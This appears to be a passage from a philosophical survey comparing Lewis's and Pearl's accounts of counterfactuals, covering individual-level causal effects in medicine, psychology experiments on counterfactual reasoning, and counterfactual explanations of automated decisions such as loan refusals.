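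The choice of framework can change what counts as a cause. In one example, Bob runs away from a ticking bomb that he could have stopped by typing in a 100-digit code. Halpern and Pearl's definition for causal models counts his running away as a cause of the explosion, because he could have typed something that would have prevented it. With Lewis's worlds, and causes limited to simple facts about the values of variables, the answer depends on what Bob would have typed if he had stayed. If he didn't know the code, running away wasn't a cause. That seems the better answer, although Halpern and Pass think Halpern and Pearl's definition does better if the code has only one digit.

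Without the limit on C, we could choose any true sentence, including "A happened or B didn't", which is true because A happened. If A hadn't happened but that sentence were still true, B couldn't have happened either, so every event would count as a cause of every other.

### Why the same logic isn't the same theory

In *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, Markus (2021) accepts only that Lewis's and Pearl's theories are weakly equivalent, meaning that we can use Lewis's notation to express Pearl's theory. In the article's electronic supplement, Markus argues that a shared formal structure is necessary for two theories to have the same content, but not sufficient, because the symbols may mean different things. For example, "distance is speed times time" and "cost is price times quantity" have the same form but are different theories. Similarly, Halpern's worlds are combinations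 of values for a few variables, while Lewis's are whole universes.

Markus also finds that the formal structures don't fully match. In Pearl's system, either "if A, would B" or "if A, would not B" is always true, while Lewis allowed both to be false, as with Bizet and Verdi. Lewis's account can handle "If one stock plunges, they all will", but Pearl's equations normally apply to one case at a time, so his theory needs an extension to describe how one stock affects another.

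The deepest difference between the two accounts is the order of explanation. Lewis kept causation out of his theory of counterfactuals because he wanted to use counterfactuals to explain causation. Pearl starts with causes and uses them to work out counterfactuals. Even if the two accounts always gave the same answers, a philosopher who wanted to know what it is for a spark to cause a fire could not accept both explanations, because together they would be circular.

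## Does Pearl's account avoid claims about what exists?

Pearl derives counterfactuals from a causal model, so his answers are only as good as that model. He can set aside whether other universes exist, but he still needs to say what makes a model correct. His writings suggest two answers. In 2000 he based counterfactuals on mechanisms in the world, and in 2018 he and Mackenzie emphasised a model that people share.

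### Mechanisms

Observations can't always determine which causal model is right, as the philosopher Jenann Ismael explains in *Causal Content and Global Laws*. Suppose a system's laws guarantee that one quantity, A, is always exactly twice another, B, and that a third, C, always follows from them. A might cause C, B might cause C, or some earlier event might cause all three. Every observation, past or future, fits all of these models. They disagree about what would happen if someone changed A or B without changing the other, which is impossible under the laws.

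The choice doesn't matter for prediction. Someone who only wants to know whether an engine will break down can treat dirty oil as a warning sign, whether or not the dirt does any damage. A mechanic who wonders whether cleaning the oil would prevent the breakdown needs to know if the dirt does damage. That question seems to have an answer even if the mechanic never touches the oil.

If there is, a correct causal model has to be right about changes that nobody ever makes. Pearl seems willing to accept this. In the preface to his book *Causality*, which Ismael quotes, he says he used to think of causality as a useful way to summarise patterns of probability, but now thinks causal relationships are the building blocks of both physical reality and our understanding of it. This is a contested claim about what exists. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that exact science should drop the notion of cause,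 because the equations of physics only relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another.

Ismael accepts Pearl's claim and thinks it much safer than claims about whole possible worlds, which nobody can test. An engineer can take a washing machine apart, vary the input to each part separately and see how the part responds. The rule for a part also covers inputs that it never receives inside the assembled machine, and the engineer can test those too. People likewise design new bridges from components whose behaviour they already understand.

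The engineer still has to infer, from the inputs already tried, what would happen with inputs nobody will ever try. But we make the same kind of inference whenever we generalise from experiments, so anyone who trusts science already accepts it. It is harder to make for counterfactuals about the universe as a whole, such as what would have happened if it had begun in a different state. Ismael thinks that people who make such claims should explain what their evidence is. Lewis's rule applies to those claims as readily as to any others, so on this view Pearl's account is easier to believe partly because it covers fewer claims.

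Ismael also considers whether the laws of physics could supply the missing facts without further facts about mechanisms. If the laws allow every rearrangement of the universe's parts, then for every intervention there is a lawful universe where it happens. Ismael replies that our ideas about which rearrangements are possible come from our knowledge of how the parts behave. That seems right, and it is also a reasonable explanation of why we find Lewis's principle of recombination plausible.

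### Agreement

Pearl and Mackenzie say that people agree about counterfactuals because they have similar minds and live in the same world. These are separate explanations with different consequences for truth.

If people agreed that the match would have lit, but only because their brains work alike, their agreement would be no reason to think it would have lit, just as the fact that most people fall for an optical illusion is no reason to believe what they see. And if agreement *made* the counterfactual true, what could have happened would depend on there being people to think about it, which is the objection to modal idealism.

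If a shared world explains the agreement, people agree because they have all seen matches light and fail to light, and have corrected their models accordingly. Their agreement is then good evidence about the mechanism by which matches light, but the mechanism, not the agreement, makes the counterfactual true. This seems the better reading of Pearl, since he wants scientists to use his method to discover things that nobody yet agrees about.

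Causal methods for checking whether an algorithm is fair often ask what would have happened to someone if their race or gender had been different. Carey and Wu point out that researchers who use these methods must say what the social categories are as well as what causes what. These categories have no agreed definition, so a causal theory about them can be incoherent, and misleading when it guides important decisions.

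*The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (2022), an article by the same authors, describes a more radical version of this objection. Pearl's surgery assumes that we can change one variable and leave the other relationships in the model alone. For example, we might change an applicant's gender and keep their choice of subject the same. Some critics reply that being likely to apply to a humanities department is part of belonging to the social group of women. If so, gender and choice of subject aren't separate things joined by an arrow, and nobody can perform the surgery even in imagination. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann propose a diagram for such cases that shows what makes up a category instead of what the category causes.

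Pearl replies that we can reason about changing someone's race or gender even if no one can do it. The same is true of many impractical changes, such as moving the moon. But we know what we are supposing when we imagine moving the moon, and critics object that we don't know this for race. Sometimes a researcher can replace the obscure question with a clear one. To find out whether a college discriminates directly, Carey and Wu suggest asking how its decisions would change if it were told to treat women's applications as men's. That is an ordinary intervention on what the admissions office believes, and a college could carry it out.

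People's disagreement about Nora's loan, the case Kasirzadeh and Smart raised, may have two sources. One is disagreement about what lenders do, which the facts can settle. The other is disagreement about what being Latina consists in, and in that case there may be no single correct model until someone states the question more precisely.

### Four kinds of patient

Pearl takes on a further commitment when outcomes involve chance. Suppose that in a very large randomised trial 70% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. Maria was in the trial, got the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it?

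Pearl's equations give one outcome for each combination of causes, so a 70% chance of recovery needs further explanation. He therefore adds a response variable, a background variable whose value is a rule giving the patient's outcome under each treatment. With two treatments and two outcomes, there are four possible rules and so four kinds of patient: those who recover only with the drug, only without it, either way, or not at all. On this account, we speak of a chance of recovery only because we don't know which kind Maria is.

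The trial doesn't settle how many patients there are of each kind. Here are two mixes, for every 100 patients:

| Kind of patient | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the drug | 30 | 60 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers either way | 40 | 10 |
| Doesn't recover either way | 30 | 0 |
| **Recoveries if everyone gets the drug** | 70 | 70 |
| **Recoveries if nobody gets it** | 40 | 40 |

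These two mixes are the extremes. Let *a* be the number of patients who recover either way. Since 70 recover with the drug, 70 − *a* need it to recover. Since 40 recover without the drug, 40 − *a* recover only without it. That leaves 100 − *a* − (70 − *a*) − (40 − *a*) = *a* − 10 patients who don't recover either way. No group can have fewer than zero members, so *a* lies between 10 and 40, and the number who need the drug lies between 30 and 60.

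Maria is one of the 70 who recover with the drug, so the chance that she needed it is between 30/70 (0.43) and 60/70 (0.86). A bigger trial wouldn't narrow this range, because both mixes produce the same results. With other recovery rates the range can be wider. If 30% recovered with the drug and 40% without it, the chance that a treated patient who recovered had needed the drug could be anything from 0 to 1.

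The statistician Philip Dawid objected to this approach in a 2000 article, which Beckers (2025) discusses in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. Dawid argued that Pearl's counterfactuals assume, without good evidence, that the world is deterministic underneath, and that they rely on variables we can't observe. We can see what happened to Maria with the drug, but not what would have happened without it, so we never find out which kind of patient she is.

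Dawid and Senn (2023) renewed the objection in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They add that even in a deterministic universe it's hard to see how Maria's kind could be fixed before treatment, when things that happen to her afterwards also affect her recovery. For example, her kind would already have to include any infection she would catch the following week. They also don't think a doctor needs to know her kind. Since 70% is more than 40%, the doctor should give her the drug, and treating everyone like her produces the most recoveries.

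### What a survey can add

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that there is more evidence about the kinds of patient than this suggests. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save one patient in ten and kill another one in ten. Suppose researchers also survey people who choose for themselves whether to take it, and all of them survive. If the drug did nothing, 10% of them would have died whatever they chose, as in the trial. So the drug must affect some people.

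In their main example, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. In a survey, 70% of men choose to take the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both among those who take it and among those who refuse.

- The choosers who survive are 70% of 70%, or 49% of all men. That is also the total who survive when everyone gets the drug, so the refusers would all die if they took it.
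- The refusers who survive are 70% of 30%, or 21% of all men. That is also the total who survive when nobody gets the drug, so the choosers would all die without it.

The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Women have almost the same trial results, but by combining these with the women's survey, Mueller and Pearl find that the drug saves about 28% of women and kills none. Nobody could have detected this difference from the trial alone.

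The calculation assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same sort of people, and that a drug works the same way whether a patient chooses it or a researcher assigns it. Dawid and Senn think these assumptions will almost never hold. They cite an arthritis drug study whose two halves followed nearly identical plans. Patients in the two halves still differed in important ways at the start, and patients who took the same drug had different results in each half.

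Dawid and Senn also object to using the answer to make decisions. A cautious doctor might give a drug only if it is at least three times as likely to save a patient as to kill him. The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, so that doctor would refuse it to men, and 21% of them would survive instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, conclude that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactuals will generally let more people die.

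In this example, however, the doctor could ask each man whether he wants the drug. If those who want it get it and the others don't, 70% survive. This approach requires only a prediction of how each group will do with each treatment, not a view about kinds of patient. The *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) makes the general point that if both sides use the same information, an analysis based on interventions always agrees with Mueller and Pearl's on whether a treatment does harm, so nobody strictly needs counterfactuals to detect harm.

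That is a strong argument about treatment decisions, but it doesn't answer Maria's question, because her treatment is over and she wants to know what it did. In his reply to Maudlin on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl added that questions about average effects avoid empiricists' "multiple worlds" objection to counterfactuals. Maria's question is about one person, so the objection still applies to it.

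### When no hidden variable is available

Beckers agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume determinism, and with Pearl that questions like Maria's have answers. He requires every variable in a causal model to stand for a real property, and he finds Pearl unclear about whether response variables do. Pearl wrote in 2011 that the value of such a variable may stand for a person's name, or for the person's characteristics that matter to the outcome. If the value stands only for a name, the variable doesn't explain why Maria recovered. If it stands for characteristics, those characteristics have to exist.

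Beckers argues that they sometimes can't, even in a deterministic world. His argument is abstract, but a dial with three positions illustrates it. Position 1 makes a lamp red, position 2 makes it green and position 3 makes it blue. Suppose the positions are fundamental, so there is only one way for the dial to be at 1. A cruder model records only whether the dial is at 1. If the dial isn't at 1, the lamp may be green or blue, and the model can give only probabilities.

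To make the crude model deterministic, we would have to add a second variable that decides between green and blue. This variable must have at least two values, and in Pearl's models every combination of background values must be possible. So there would be two different ways for the dial to be at 1, one for each value of the new variable, but we supposed that there was only one.

One could replace the crude variable with the dial's position, but Beckers replies that no one has a good rule for choosing variables that rules out such cases in advance. He also points out that many useful variables, such as "inflation" or "civil war", have no settled translation into finer ones. Even with the dial, it is unclear which change "if the dial hadn't been at 1" describes, since we could move it to 2 or to 3. Pearl's taxi example raised the same difficulty, and Pearl was cautious about it. The argument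 shows that some respectable models have no realistic deterministic extension, so Pearl's method is less general than he claimed. But the lamp's behaviour in this example is still deterministic, so the argument gives no reason to think that Maria's recovery was a matter of chance.

Beckers then proposes a way to answer Maria's question without hidden kinds. Suppose the model is complete, so it leaves out no cause of recovery. Maria had a 0.7 chance of recovering with the drug, and she recovered. Without it, she would have had a 0.4 chance. Her recovery with the drug doesn't change that 0.4 chance, so the chance that she wouldn't have recovered without the drug is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

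This amounts to treating the two outcomes as independent, like the results of two different coins, only one of which is tossed. In every 100 patients, 70 × 0.6 = 42 would recover with the drug but not without it, and 42/70 is again 0.6. Beckers reports an example that Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil use to defend the same assumption. A person must spin and fire one of two revolvers, each loaded with one bullet. The first has six chambers and the second has seven. Surviving the first is no evidence about whether they would have survived the second. Beckers shows that his answer also agrees with a proposal by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern, and with Dawid's 2000 suggestion about what to say if a model included every relevant factor.

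The requirement that the model be complete is very hard to meet in medicine. Suppose half the patients have mild cases, of whom 90% recover with the drug and 70% without it. The other half have severe cases, of whom 50% recover with the drug and 10% without it. The overall rates are still 70% with the drug and 40% without it. But if we apply Beckers's rule to each group separately, 13.5 of every 100 treated patients have mild cases and recover only because of the drug, and 22.5 have severe cases and recover only because of it. The chance that a treated patient who recovered needed the drug is then 36/70, or about 0.51. So 0.6 is the right answer for Maria only if nothing else about her matters. Beckers says his method is practical mainly where we can establish completeness, as with computer programs and manufacturing processes that people have built.

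His method also requires that once we know a common cause, its effects give no further information about each other. Beckers admits that this can fail. If two displays copy a number from 1 to 100, and the model records only whether that number is above 40, the displays still match perfectly and the model can't explain why.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl has a good answer to the charge that his results depend on determinism, because the range from 0.43 to 0.86 doesn't depend on it. We needed only the two recovery rates to derive it, and the assumption that each *pair* of outcomes, with the drug and without it, has some probability. Beckers's 0.6 and the 0.51 for mild and severe cases both lie inside the range. Someone who doesn't know the mix should report the range, as Pearl does.

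Pearl can also say that the hidden factors are usually ordinary. In 2000 he and Jin Tian said that background variables stand for such things as a person's physiology, previous history and state of mind, and the time and manner of the exposure. Doctors already believe in all of these, and they look for such factors when a drug works for some patients and fails for others. If they attributed the unexplained differences to chance, they might miss a genetic marker that would save lives. This is a good reason to assume determinism in research, but the assumption can be useful there even if it is sometimes false.

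If it turns out to be false, Pearl can keep most of his method. Beckers proves that his own answers match those from exactly one of the models Pearl already allows, the one that makes the two outcomes independent. Pearl could use that model when he has reason to think no hidden factors remain, and keep looking for them otherwise. But he would have to give up the claim that a response variable always describes something in the patient.

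Even then he has to believe that Maria would have had some definite chance of recovering without the drug, although she received it. The evidence for that chance is the recovery rate among the trial's untreated patients, who lived in the same world as Maria.

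## Do people evaluate counterfactuals by changing a causal model in the mind?

Pearl calls the psychological evidence for his account mixed, citing Steven Sloman and David Lagnado on one side and Lance Rips on the other. These psychologists asked people what else would have been different if one thing had changed. Older research looks at which changes people imagine in the first place.

### What people undo

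The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1981) suggested in *The Simulation Heuristic* that people often judge what might happen, or might have happened, by running the situation in their minds like a computer simulation. They choose the starting conditions, let events unfold and consider an outcome more likely the more easily the simulation reaches it.

Suppose Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time. Tees's flight was late and left five minutes before they arrived. When Kahneman and Tversky asked students which man would be more upset, 96% chose Tees, even though both men missed their flights and both had expected to. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that Tees would be more upset because he can easily imagine arriving five minutes earlier, while Crane would have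 to imagine saving half an hour.

In a second study, 123 students read about Mr. Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car at a junction. In one version, Jones had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. The students then finished the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. When the route was unusual, 33 students changed the route and 2 changed the time he left. When the time was unusual, 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time. Nobody wrote that Jones would have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, though that would have been a tiny change.

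Kahneman and Tversky compare this to cross-country skiing. Replacing something unusual with something normal is like going downhill, and adding an unlikely event is like climbing. The students mostly made downhill changes. This pattern fits Huber's ranking of worlds by how normal they are better than it fits Lewis's priorities, which give no special weight to what is usual.

The students also tended to change something about the person they were thinking about. In another version of the story, the teenager, Tom, had quarrelled with his father and grabbed the car keys from a table. Of the students who completed the sentence for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28% of those who completed it for Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

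Byrne (2016) reviews later research in *Counterfactual Thought*. Besides exceptional events, people tend to mentally undo things that somebody could control, things somebody did rather than failed to do, and the latest in a series of unconnected events. In an example of the last tendency, Alicia and Laura will each win $1,000 if their coins land the same way up. Alicia tosses heads, then Laura tosses tails. People expect Laura to feel more guilt, although the two tosses contributed equally to the loss.

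Byrne's explanation is that people's picture of the facts sometimes already contains an alternative. Lisa moves her shares from one company to another and loses $1,000. Jenny thinks about moving hers, decides not to, and loses the same amount. People judge that Lisa feels worse, and only her story includes an earlier situation to go back to. If this is right, supplying a different alternative should change what people undo, and it does. In one version of the coin game, the first player tosses heads, a technical hitch forces a restart, and then the first player tosses tails and the second tosses heads. People then undo the first player's toss, not the most recent one.

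Most of these results neither support nor contradict Pearl's account, because his method starts after someone has chosen which change to imagine, and these studies show which changes people choose. The studies do raise a problem for the idea that people find causes simply by mentally undoing events. People name the intoxicated driver when asked what caused a crash like Jones's, but when asked how it could have turned out differently, they imagine Jones taking his usual route home. Byrne suggests that people imagining alternatives look for ways to prevent the outcome, which needn't involve its main cause.

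### Running a scenario and solving equations

Running a scenario in the mind differs from altering an equation and solving it. In the exam model, we replaced 4 hours with 6 and calculated that the student would have scored 90. That calculation doesn't represent what happens during the two extra hours at a desk. Someone running the scenario would imagine those hours in order and might notice the student getting tired. They would also get a feeling for how easily a high mark comes about, whereas the equation gives a number.

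Pearl's surgery also determines what stays the same, which Kahneman and Tversky left open. They considered how someone would work out the consequences of a civil war in Saudi Arabia. The person could add the war to the country as it is and change only what consistency requires, which resembles surgery. Or they could first adjust their picture of the country until a civil war was unsurprising and then see what followed, which resembles backtracking from an event to its causes.

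The two kinds of process could still work together, since people might alter a causal model and then run it to see the result. The best evidence that people simulate the result comes from eye movements. In a 2017 experiment by the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and four colleagues, people watched clips of two billiard balls colliding, after which the second went through a gate or missed it. Some people judged whether the first ball had caused the second to go through or prevented it. While they watched, their eyes moved along the path the second ball would have taken if the first had not been there. People who only had to judge the actual outcome looked along that path far less often. The more certain people were that the outcome would have been different without the first ball, the more strongly they said that ball was the cause.

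This finding is important because nobody had asked the people judging causes to think about a counterfactual. They could have calculated where the ball would end up without the points in between, so tracing a path suggests that they were imagining the movement itself. But the experiment can't show whether people use surgery or backtracking. The clips didn't show what had set the first ball moving, so there were no earlier causes to reason back to. People may also reason differently about Oswald than about billiard balls they are watching.

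Byrne reports other signs that people treat an imagined event somewhat like a real one. In one experiment, people chose one of two actions to perform, such as clapping their hands or snapping their fingers. If they later imagined having done the other action, they were more likely to falsely remember doing it.

### Do people leave the causes alone?

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, tested Pearl's surgery. They divided 238 students at the University of Texas into two groups. One group read that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred. This is the structure of the firing squad, with the captain as A, the soldiers as B and C, and the prisoner's death as D. The students then answered two questions: if B had not occurred, would D still have occurred, and would A have occurred?

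Under Pearl's method, the answer to both questions is yes, because we replace B's equation and leave A alone, so A still brings about D through C. In this group, 80% said yes to the first question and 79% to the second. The other group read the same story with "if A then B" in place of "A causes B", and likewise for the other links, and only 57% and 36% said yes. People seem to treat causal statements differently from "if–then" statements, as Pearl would expect.

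In a later experiment, 78 students at Brown University read that all rocketships have two components and that component A causes component B to operate. Sloman and Lagnado asked about half of them to suppose that B were not operating, and 68% said that A would still operate. They asked the others to suppose that somebody or something *prevented* B from operating, and 89% said that A would still operate. So people follow Pearl more closely when the question describes an intervention. That wording makes for a fairly easy test of his account, because "prevented" already explains why B is off without any fault in A. With the more ordinary wording, nearly a third of the students did not say that A would still operate.

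Rips (2010) asked similar questions about imaginary machines and got very different results. In one machine, either A or B was enough to make C operate, and C made D operate. On Pearl's account, if C had not operated, A would have operated as before. But Byrne reports that people judged that A would not have operated, presumably because C couldn't be off if A or B was on.

These answers fit a theory that the philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed in 2005. It keeps every causal law and changes as few other things as possible, whereas Pearl's account breaks one causal link and leaves the past unchanged. On Hiddleston's theory, if A always makes B operate and we suppose B is off, then A must be off too.

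Rips and Brian Edwards later used a machine with the same structure as Sloman and Lagnado's, and almost everyone gave the opposite answers from those of Sloman and Lagnado's students. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado noticed a difference in procedure that might explain the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the final effect first. Rips and Edwards let participants answer in any order, and the participants mostly worked forwards from the first cause.

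Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards experiment with 40 people online and got almost the same results. They then recruited 320 people, gave each a single machine, and fixed the order of the questions. For each order, the table shows how many of the 160 people gave all the answers that follow from each theory.

| First question | As Pearl's theory predicts | As Hiddleston's theory predicts | Neither |
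|---|---|---|---|
| About the first cause, A | 42 | 36 | 82 |
| About the final effect, D | 68 | 15 | 77 |

Gerstenberg and colleagues think people reason about one part of the machine at a time. Someone asked whether D would operate without B notices that C can make D operate and says yes, without considering A. Someone who starts with A has to explain how B could be off when A always turns it on. Some people decide that B is faulty, and others that A was off.

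Neither Pearl's theory nor Hiddleston's predicts an effect of order, and about half the people matched neither theory. This result counts against the view that people alter a complete causal model once and then read all the answers off it, but it is compatible with people altering small pieces of a model as each question comes up. The choice of verb also matters, since Rips and Edwards found less backtracking when they said that a component had "failed" than when they said it had "not operated", probably because "failed" suggests a fault in that component alone.

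### Letting the background change

Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, make room for backtracking by keeping Pearl's equations but allowing the background to vary. For each background variable, the imagined situation copies the actual value with probability *s*, which they call stability. Otherwise it takes a fresh value at random, according to how common each value is:

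P(imagined value) = *s* × (1 if it equals the actual value, 0 if not) + (1 − *s*) × (how common that value is)

If *s* is 1, the result is Pearl's model. If *s* is 0, the actual facts make no difference to the imagined background.

Suppose I cook bacon on 90% of days, the smoke sets off the alarm on 90% of those days, and nothing else ever sets it off. Today I cooked bacon and the alarm sounded. If it hadn't sounded, would I have cooked bacon? Pearl's answer is that I certainly would have. On Lucas and Kemp's model with *s* = 0.5, it goes like this:

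1. The chance of bacon in the imagined situation, before we take the silent alarm into account, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The chance that the air would carry any smoke to the alarm is also 0.95.
2. The alarm is silent if there is no bacon, which has a probability of 0.05, or if there is bacon but the smoke misses the alarm, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.
3. Given that the alarm is silent, the chance of bacon is 0.0475 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or about 0.49.

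To work out what would have happened if somebody had disabled the alarm, we skip the last two steps, because disabling it explains the silence. The chance of bacon therefore stays at 0.95. So the same model allows backtracking when we imagine finding the alarm silent, but mostly rules it out when we imagine silencing it.

Lucas and Kemp tested whether people evaluate counterfactuals this way in six experiments about hormones in mice. They analyzed answers from 64 people, after excluding 47 others who got a check question wrong. In one experiment, hormone A caused B and B caused C, and all three were present in a mouse. People were more likely to say that A would still have been present if a special food had blocked B than if they had merely observed that B was absent.

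Another experiment involved only two hormones, A and B, both rare and neither affecting the other. People learned that a mouse had both, then judged how likely it was that B would still have been present if A had been absent. On Pearl's account the probability is 1, since B doesn't depend on A. People put it at only 0.53 if they had observed that A was absent, and 0.72 if a special food had blocked A. A comparison group that never learned the mouse had B gave lower probabilities, 0.41 and 0.46. So people carried the actual facts over into the imagined situation, but with less confidence than Pearl's method requires.

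A theory of minimal change also predicted people's judgments poorly. In a fourth experiment, either A or B alone was enough to produce C, and almost all mice had both A and B. One mouse had none of the three. If C had been present in that mouse, one cause would have been enough to explain it, so a theory of minimal change adds only one. But people judged A and B each more likely to be present than absent. They seem to have imagined a more typical mouse, much as Kahneman and Tversky's students gave Mr. Jones a more typical drive home.

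Across the six experiments, the correlation between people's average judgments and the predictions was 0.95 for Lucas and Kemp's model, 0.70 for Rips's and 0.21 for Pearl's. The comparison somewhat favors Lucas and Kemp's model, because they chose the value of *s*, 0.53, to fit these data, while Pearl's model has no adjustable parameters and predicts complete certainty, which hesitant people will rarely match. When Lucas and Kemp allowed for guessing, the errors of Pearl's model fell a lot but remained more than twice as large as those of their own. On the data from Rips's four earlier experiments, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.86 for Lucas and Kemp's model and 0.85 for Rips's. Pearl's surgery still seems to be only part of what people do, since they backtrack less when they imagine an intervention.

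One of the six experiments bears on Pearl's response variables. In one story, hormone A usually produced C, but in a few mice it did the reverse. In the other, a third hormone explained which mice were the exceptions. People gave similar answers about C in both stories, 0.59 and 0.67, as we would expect if they assume that a hidden cause lies behind apparent chance. Failing to find a difference among 64 people is weak evidence that there is none. Even if people do think this way, it doesn't follow that, before Maria took the drug, she was already the kind of patient who needed it.

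### Two switches

Linguists and philosophers have tested the logic of counterfactuals in a similar way. In 2018, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion published an online experiment about a light with two switches. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down, and off otherwise. At the moment both are up and the light is on. Now consider two sentences:

- If A or B were not up, the light would be off.
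- If A and B were not both up, the light would be off.

In elementary logic, the two antecedents are equivalent. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* reports that most people who read the first sentence judged it true, but most who read the second judged it false or said its truth was undetermined.

Lewis's rule has trouble with the second sentence. Moving one switch is surely a smaller change than moving two, so in the closest worlds where the switches aren't both up, exactly one is down and the light is off. The sentence should therefore be true under Lewis's rule. But people apparently also considered the case where both switches are down and the light is on.

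Ciardelli and colleagues conclude that we should hold fixed the facts the antecedent doesn't put in question and let the others vary freely, rather than look for the smallest change. To apply this to the switches, they extend Pearl's interventions. "Not both up" puts the position of each switch in question, so we consider every combination except up and up. "A or B" raises two suppositions, one about each switch, and the light goes off in both.

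Lassiter objects that this is too permissive. Suppose ten riflemen fire at a prisoner on a colonel's order. "If they had not all fired, the prisoner would still have died" seems true. But if we let all the riflemen's actions vary freely, we must include the case where none of them fires, and then the sentence isn't true. Similarly, we accept that if not all of the 90,000 fans at a concert had come, there would still have been a big crowd, because we don't take seriously the possibility that everyone stayed at home.

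Lassiter's solution is to consider all the ways of making the antecedent true but weight them by how likely they are, given what we know about the causes. It's very unlikely that ten riflemen would all independently hold fire. The story about the light doesn't explain how anyone sets the switches, so there is no reason to think that both being down is unlikely. The weighting explains why people ignore a large change in one case and consider it in the other, and it agrees with Lucas and Kemp's finding that people are drawn to likely situations as well as to nearby ones. A defender of Lewis could say that probability is one of the things that make a world close. That would keep his rule but abandon the four priorities of his 1979 paper, which don't mention probability.

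### What people's answers can't settle

Gallow's example in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* casts doubt on the claim that people who backtrack are wrong, and on the claim that they are evidence against Pearl. You and I are on a high roof with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live. I held fixed the missing net, while you held fixed your wish to stay alive, and neither of us seems to have said anything false.

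The philosopher Frank Jackson, who devised the example, disagrees. He thinks your reply confuses a counterfactual with an ordinary "if" and is false as a counterfactual. But if Gallow is right, people who backtrack in Rips's experiments may be answering a different question correctly. The experiments would then measure how people interpret the question as well as how they work out the answer.

Experiments are good evidence about what counterfactual sentences mean, because the meaning of an English sentence depends on how people use it. Lewis built his own theory from counterfactuals that he was sure people accept. If most speakers respond to "if C were not operating" by reasoning back to C's causes, a theory of what such sentences mean has to allow it.

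But once it is clear what someone is asking, psychology can't determine the right answer. Gerstenberg and colleagues changed many people's answers about D by asking about A first, though the description of the machine stayed the same. Asking about A may have changed what people took the question about D to mean, in which case both groups may have been right. If it didn't, some of them made a mistake. Either way, whether D would run with B disconnected depends on how the machine works, which somebody could test by building one and disconnecting B.

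## Which account do AI methods follow when they compute a counterfactual?

AI researchers mostly compute counterfactuals about people who have received a decision from a computer program, such as loan applicants. An applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, or whether someone of another race would have received the same one. Kasirzadeh and Smart observe that work on the first question mainly appeals to Lewis's closest worlds, while work on the second uses Pearl's causal models. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same applicant. But the methods that appeal to closest worlds don't measure closeness as Lewis did, and in the example that critics use against them, Lewis's own rule supports the critics.

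### The nearest input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to explain automated decisions to people without describing the inner workings of the program, which may involve millions of numbers. In their example, a bank tells a customer that it refused a loan because they earned £30,000, and that it would have granted the loan if they had earned £45,000. This is what they call a counterfactual explanation, which gives new values for some inputs that would have changed the result if "all other variables had remained constant". Ideally, it describes the closest possible world with the new result.

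To find such a world, a computer keeps the decision rule *f* fixed and looks for the input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, y′ is the result they want, and d is the distance between x and the altered input x′. The computer raises the weight λ until x′ gives a result close enough to y′.

The counterfactual a method computes depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their race, college grades and admission test scores. The network predicted a below-average mark for one white student, and the table shows what would have made the prediction average.

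| Measure of distance | College grades | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| (The student's actual record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for how much each input varies | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, adjusted in a similar way | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American college grades normally stop at about 4, so the first answer describes a student who couldn't exist. For black students, all three measures also changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the predictions don't depend on race, because it describes only one way to change the result.

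These worlds are close in a different sense from Lewis's. He gave approximate similarity little or no weight, but d measures only that. His closest worlds also follow our laws after a small miracle, while the formula does not require a change in one input to have its usual effects on the others. Wachter and colleagues say their method is more like Pearl's surgeries than Lewis's miracles, although it uses no causal model.

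They had reasons to leave causes out. Accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. People may also use the explanations to look for mistakes in their records, and a clerk's typing error in the income field has no effect on the customer's savings. So it is correct to hold the other inputs constant for "If the form had given my income as £45,000, the bank would have approved the loan".

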